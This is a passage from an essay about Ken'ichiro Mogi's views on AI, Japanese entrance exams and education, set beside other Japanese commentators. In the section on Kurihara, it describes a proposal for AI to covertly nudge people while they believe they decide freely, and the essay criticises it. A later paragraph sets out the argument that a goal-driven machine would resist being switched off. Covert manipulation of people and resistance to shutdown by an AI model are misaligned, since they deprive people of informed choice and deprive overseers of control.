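The result also casts doubt on the popular idea that entrance exams should test thinking. Andreas Schleicher, the education director of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, told journalists in Tokyo in May 2023 that AI would eventually solve most entrance-exam questions. He wanted exams to test thinking instead, as Koiwai (2023) reported in *教育、入学試験の根本的見直しを* ("Rethink Education and Entrance Exams from the Ground Up"). But Todai already asks for long written answers, the kind on which the chatbot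 scored zero, and AI now writes them better than the candidates do. Examiners are unlikely to find a kind of thinking that a written exam can test and that AI won't soon match.

### What schools and universities have changed

Mogi's picture of one national race was already incomplete in 2019 and is more so now. Just over half of new students at Japanese universities get in by a school's recommendation or a broader assessment with interviews and essays, rather than by the general exam. The Common Test replaced the Centre Test as the national test in 2021, and some people find it so gruelling that they want the old one back. Nishioka (2026), in *｢共通テストがしんどい｣* ("The Common Test Is Gruelling"), lists the progress of AI among the reasons for the change.

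Some universities set questions on AI itself. The education faculty of Kagoshima University gave candidates a text on living with AI and a question whose answer they could not memorise. They had to explain, in 600 to 1,000 characters, what schools and teachers should do so that people and AI can learn from each other.

The education ministry neither bans generative AI in the classroom nor requires it. Under its December 2024 guideline, schools should treat chatbot output as reference material, leave the final judgment to a person, and let pupils use AI where it serves the purpose of the lesson. According to Recruit's *AI時代の「考える力」* (2026) ("The Power to Think in the Age of AI"), universities first saw AI as a threat and a means of cheating, but many then wrote policies for using it.

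The ministry also has a programme that gives every pupil a computer or tablet. Kariya (2026), in *〈教育DXの盲点〉* ("The Blind Spot of Digital Education"), describes how the programme is now being combined with AI to tailor lessons to each child, and complains that planners have neglected the essential questions. Mogi's red ocean suggests one such question, because AI tutoring that raised every child's marks equally would leave their ranking unchanged.

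Some of the advice now reaching the ministry resembles the Soka lecture. Uenoyama (2026), in *AI時代において重要となる教育とは* ("What Education Will Matter in the Age of AI"), argued in July that AI has lowered the relative value of possessing knowledge, and that schools should ask how to increase pupils' motivation. He runs an AI company, PKSHA Technology, and drew on watching entrepreneurs, who learn most of what they need only once they need it. He added a qualification missing from Mogi's lecture, that AI offers a fast route to knowledge only for people who want to take it. A school that relies on enthusiasm will do least for pupils who have none yet, many of whom study only because of exams.

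### The case for exams

An exam certifies that a candidate can do something useful, and it decides who gets a scarce place. AI has made the certification less valuable, because employers will pay less for a skill that a chatbot supplies, but it has hardly affected the exam's use in selection. Despite ChatGPT's top mark at Todai, the exam can still distinguish between candidates as well as before, as long as they sit it without ChatGPT.

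There is a strong case that exams are a fair way to do this second job. Everyone answers the same questions on the same day, and the marker doesn't know who the students' parents are. Cram schools cost money, so rich families still have an advantage, but the alternatives can favour them more. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2023 that children from the richest 1 per cent of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of a dozen elite universities, including Harvard, as middle-class children with the same test scores. Harvard, which Mogi held up as a model, stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic but brought the requirement back in 2024, partly because scores help it find able applicants from schools it knows little about. Chatbots strengthen the case for exams, since a university can no longer be sure who wrote an essay at home.

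Mogi did not discuss fairness at Soka. He praised Harvard for looking at applicants from many angles and left it there.

The other argument for exams is that they make pupils learn things they need. Arai and Ozaki (2017), in *デジタライゼーション時代に求められる人材育成* ("Training People for the Age of Digitalisation"), tested reading and found that quite a few people read superficially, much as the Todai robot did. They wanted Japanese lessons to spend more time on reading for meaning. In 2024 Arai told the ministry that users will almost never notice what a chatbot makes up unless they have strong reading skills, can check facts, and know the subject at an expert level. Chatbots have improved enormously since then, but they still guess, and their mistakes become harder to catch as their writing improves.

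This is an argument for knowledge, and only indirectly for the hensachi. *第2回までの議論についてのコメント* (2024), a set of comments submitted to the ministry's panel on generative AI, usefully distinguishes "living knowledge", which pupils can extend and apply to new problems, from stored fragments of knowledge. It recommends that schools aim for the first and care less about how many fragments a pupil has stored. The comments also said that AI cannot create new knowledge. Its recent work in mathematics has disproved that, but the advice about children doesn't depend on it.

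Mogi could accept most of this. In his 2025 book, he recommends vocabulary, judgment and the ability to doubt. A pupil who has never heard of Babur has no reason to doubt a paragraph about him, and vocabulary comes largely from reading. The examiners who set passages from Mogi's books are testing something quite close to what he recommends.

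## Where does he stand among Japanese commentators on AI?

Mogi's best-documented conversation about AI with a Japanese technologist took place in Osaka on 17 July 2025, at a forum run by Hitachi. He spoke with Jun Abe, an executive vice-president who has run the company's IT business, about what becomes of *ikigai* when AI does more of the work. The moderator, Yoshimitsu Kaji, showed a forecast that Japan will be short of 11 million workers by 2040, so the discussion started from a shortage of workers rather than jobs. It is harder to find public exchanges about AI between Mogi and the media artist Yoichi Ochiai, the robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, or Hiroaki Kitano, who has long led Sony CSL.

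### Who should decide?

Abe recalled that when he took problems to his bosses as a young man, they told him to decide for himself. He asked Mogi whether people should leave decisions to AI. Mogi said that a choice expresses the chooser's values, that values belong to people, and that nobody would let AI pick their partner for life. Abe agreed, though he remarked that matching apps were working hard at it these days. That remark weakens Mogi's argument more than Abe seems to have intended. The app's user makes the final choice, but only from the few people the software has selected, so software can make most of a decision even when a person makes the final choice.

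Mogi also wanted a "human in the loop", a person who can step in when an automated system reaches its limits. His example was Apollo 13, whose crew got home after an accident in 1970 by doing things nobody had tried before. The case shows that people coped better than the computers of 1970, but not that people overseeing an automated system will stay ready to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators to handle rare emergencies while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them.

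Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, would eventually let AI make some of the decisions that Mogi wants people to keep. He was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence when he published *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("The Social Change That Living with AI Will Bring"; Kurihara, 2024) in a journal of the communications ministry. The paper distinguishes AI as a tool from autonomous AI. A tool is like a penknife with many blades from which the user chooses, while autonomous AI would understand the situation and choose the blade itself. It needs a broad purpose set by a designer, such as keeping the house clean, and works out the smaller goals on its own. Kurihara warns that people could lose control completely if an AI rewrote its own purpose.

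Kurihara still wants people to learn to trust such systems, because he doubts that humanity can stop global warming or war unaided. Measures that help a whole society often hurt some of its members, so politicians find them hard to impose. An AI could propose them without hesitating, and people might accept its advice after enough good experiences with smaller decisions. He compares a trusted AI to a parent who refuses a child a sweet drink for the sake of its health. Mogi also imagines AI as a parent, but one that gives the child confidence.

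Kurihara says that people who followed a trusted AI would be choosing freely, but he also hopes that AI will watch over people and nudge them discreetly while they believe that they are solving their problems themselves. He ends with a scene from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which the Monkey King flies to the end of the world and discovers that he never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara thinks it a pity that the Buddha let the Monkey King find out. People cannot consent to guidance they don't know about, which undermines his claim about free choice, and he admits that propaganda abuses the same technique. Mogi's rule that people must decide is vague about matching apps, but it clearly excludes hidden guidance.

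### Can a machine inherit a craft?

Mogi and Abe nearly disagreed about skilled work. Abe described a Hitachi system that checks pumps by their sound, as a veteran technician would. It describes the sound in words, for example as a frog's croak, and advises the user to check the filter. Mogi replied that intuition comes from the body, and that veterans' unspoken knowledge is supposed to be hard to replace with AI. Abe then described an AI agent that Hitachi had developed with Daikin, the air-conditioner maker. Engineers gave it the drawings and taught it the order in which experienced maintenance workers look for a fault, starting with spreading out those drawings. It identifies a cause and a remedy in under ten seconds, with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

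If the agent does as well in other factories, much of the know-how that seemed to depend on the body can be written down. Mogi lists acting through a body among the things that may need consciousness, so he had a reason to object, but he praised the project as a good model of people and AI improving each other. Abe said that the agent trains young technicians, who then teach it things the veterans never encountered. This would answer Bainbridge's worry if the young technicians worked through the reasoning themselves, but not if they only read the answer off a screen.

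Kaji openly objected that afternoon to calling *ikigai* a global "strength", arguing that it should not be about winning. Mogi suggested asking instead what people want, and gave the example of *kintsugi*, the repair of broken pottery with lacquer and gold, which has become fashionable abroad.

Six years earlier, Mogi had seemed less attached to craftsmen. On 28 May 2019 he spoke at a members-only business salon at Roppongi Hills in Tokyo. According to Io's summary, *The 1st AI Salon*, he mentioned his friend Takafumi Horie, an internet entrepreneur who had caused an uproar by calling it stupid for sushi chefs to train for years. Mogi said Horie's claim had come true in the world of AI. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and shogi and surpassed people after a few hours of playing against itself.

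One of the heroes of Mogi's *IKIGAI* is a sushi chef. Abe told the Osaka audience that he remembered the book for this chef, who was still working at 96 and made sushi to see his customers smile. Mogi can admire both the chef and AlphaZero because a game has a clear score, and the chef isn't trying to reach a given level as fast as possible. Mogi didn't explain this in Roppongi, so a manager there could easily have concluded that apprenticeships were finished.

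### Matsuo and the government

Mogi told the same salon that AI had become an arms race with almost no room for the Japanese. He criticised the trade ministry's big projects, such as the "fifth generation" computer of the 1980s, as innovation for honour students. He suggested a way forward based on the views of Yutaka Matsuo, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. According to Mogi, Matsuo thought that AI lacked dexterity and that Japan should invest more in that area, which could mean robots that make sushi, prune trees or care for the sick.

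Mogi added Japanese culture to this. He spoke of the crews who clean a bullet train in seven minutes, of seasonal cooking, and of the *Man'yōshū*, an ancient anthology that includes poems by unknown farmers alongside those of emperors. His description of Japan is appealing but gives an investor little guidance, whereas Matsuo's idea suggests machines that a company could build.

Matsuo advises the kind of officials Mogi criticises. The profile in Matsuo (2022), *IT・AIの進化と地方再生* ("Progress in IT and AI, and Regional Revival"), lists his seat on the government's council for a "new form of capitalism" and his directorship at SoftBank Group, the technology investor. In 2023 he became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council. He joined the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute and a trade ministry official in the Japan Economic Foundation's roundtable *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024) ("Is AI Humanity's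 Enemy or Ally?"). The moderator there asked what regulation would be appropriate, whereas Hitachi asked Mogi about purpose in life.

Matsuo has worried less than Kurihara about machines with aims of their own. In a 2015 book on whether AI will surpass people, he argued that intelligence and life are different things, and that a machine without a living creature's drive to survive has no reason to conquer anyone. The usual reply is that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to resist human control, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Mogi's view is compatible with this reply, since he says that keeping AI unconscious would not guarantee good behaviour.

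Matsuo in effect advises the public to study. Since 2017 he has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, which certifies people in deep learning by examination, an approach Mogi would not take. Matsuo also appears on television, so this does not set Mogi apart from the specialists. Matsuo Lab's *Prof. Matsuo's comments were published in Asahi Shimbun Digital* lists Matsuo's appearances on NHK in 2016 and a new programme in July 2025.

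### What AI does to its users

Kuniyoshi Sakai, who studies language and the brain at the same graduate school where Mogi has his laboratory, is much more hostile to AI than Mogi. In his slides for a lecture on 9 May 2025, *脳を変える教養、AIに変えさせない教養* ("Learning That Changes the Brain, Learning That AI Must Not Change"; Sakai, 2025), he calls present AI a threat to the brain. He argues that people use it to make things easier for themselves and excuse this as efficiency, but their brains go unused. He also fears that people will pick whatever answers flatter them, and that readers and writers will lose trust in each other. He proposes regulating AI and bringing back reading.

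Sakai supports his argument with no measurements, but there is evidence for part of it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let Turkish secondary-school pupils practise mathematics with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Pupils who had an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. Convenience can therefore reduce learning, as Sakai says, but the trial is better evidence for improving the design of AI tools than for avoiding them. That is closer to Mogi's hope that AI will extend people's abilities.

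The two neuroscientists also differ about language. Sakai believes, as the linguist Noam Chomsky does, that people are born with a universal grammar, and he considers it the source of human creativity. Mogi does not include fluent speech in his list of things that may need consciousness. The stronger versions of Sakai's view are hard to reconcile with language models, which write grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar, although they need far more text than any child hears. Sakai also finds it reckless to design AI before people understand themselves scientifically. Mogi complains of the same ignorance but concludes that scientists should study consciousness faster.

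Noriko Arai, the mathematician behind the Todai robot, shares Sakai's belief in the importance of reading. She wrote in a bestselling 2018 book that the singularity would not come, whereas Mogi takes the prospect of superintelligent AI seriously. Progress in AI since then has supported his view more than hers, though her advice to learn to read closely is sound either way.

In 2019, Mogi himself worried about the quantity of machine-written text. He told the Roppongi salon about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had declined to release in full. He imagined his friend Kazuyo Katsuma, a critic and author, waking up to 10,000 one-star reviews of her new book. Until then, the effort of writing had limited how much spiteful text people could produce. He foresaw an internet with 10,000 machine-written texts for every human one. GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than he had imagined,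 and OpenAI released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But Mogi had understood well before chatbots became popular that language models could remove the limit that effort had imposed.

Kurihara has since taken the same problem further, writing that the internet is becoming a place that people should not enter directly. Unlike Sakai, who would rather give readers a book, he wants everyone to have an AI companion that fetches information for them and looks for variety as well as what they like. Readers would then depend on the companion's selection.

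### Speaking outside his field

The obvious criticism of Mogi is that he relies on his authority as a brain scientist in subjects where it doesn't apply. In the Roppongi talk, for example, he told the managers that people who are too clever adapt badly. His evidence was a chess player who, he said, never became world champion because he was too clever to concentrate on chess and took a mathematics degree at Oxford. The description fits the English grandmaster John Nunn, and the explanation resembles one that the champion Magnus Carlsen once gave in an interview. That explanation is one player's opinion of another, and it doesn't show that clever people in general adapt badly.

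Mogi then mentioned Donald Trump and Boris Johnson and said that the age of AI needs leaders who are "disruptors". He thought society was relatively safe even if its leaders talked nonsense, because the infrastructure worked. His reasoning came from optimisation, where a program that accepts only small improvements can get stuck in a local minimum. Every small step from there makes things worse, but a large jump may reach a better solution further off. Most large jumps land somewhere worse, which hardly matters if a program can go back, but a country often can't. Within a year, a pandemic had also made it dangerous for leaders to talk nonsense.

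Mogi knows more than his lectures sometimes suggest. In his Soka lecture, he simplified Spearman's work for the students so much that he got it wrong. Five days later, in Roppongi, he described Spearman's general factor correctly and credited modern brain imaging with linking it to the frontal lobes.

Specialists also comment on matters outside their fields. Kurihara's article moves from software to war and political scandals, and Sakai's slides include a long statement in favour of paper textbooks. No profession has special authority on how people should live with AI, so Mogi is as entitled to an opinion as they are. His factual errors are harder to excuse, because his listeners trust him as a scientist and mostly cannot check what he says.

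### Who takes up what he says?

The press reports even Mogi's passing remarks. On 27 October 2026 he posted on X about "INMU KING", a song people were discussing online. He called it well made and wondered whether it could reach NHK's annual song contest, *Kōhaku*. J-CAST News covered the posts the next day in *茂木健一郎氏「INMU KINGはよくできている」 「これが紅白に行く世界線はあるのか」* (2026). This is good evidence that his name attracts readers, but reports of what he says about AI are harder to find.

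Abe is a clearer case of somebody acting on Mogi's work. He read *IKIGAI* a few years before they met in Osaka, and he recommended it to colleagues in New Year greetings, on the company's internal network and on trips abroad. He liked it because it matched the pride in workmanship he already saw at Hitachi. The company was by then putting generative AI at the centre of its business, but Abe did not credit Mogi with changing how it built or used AI.
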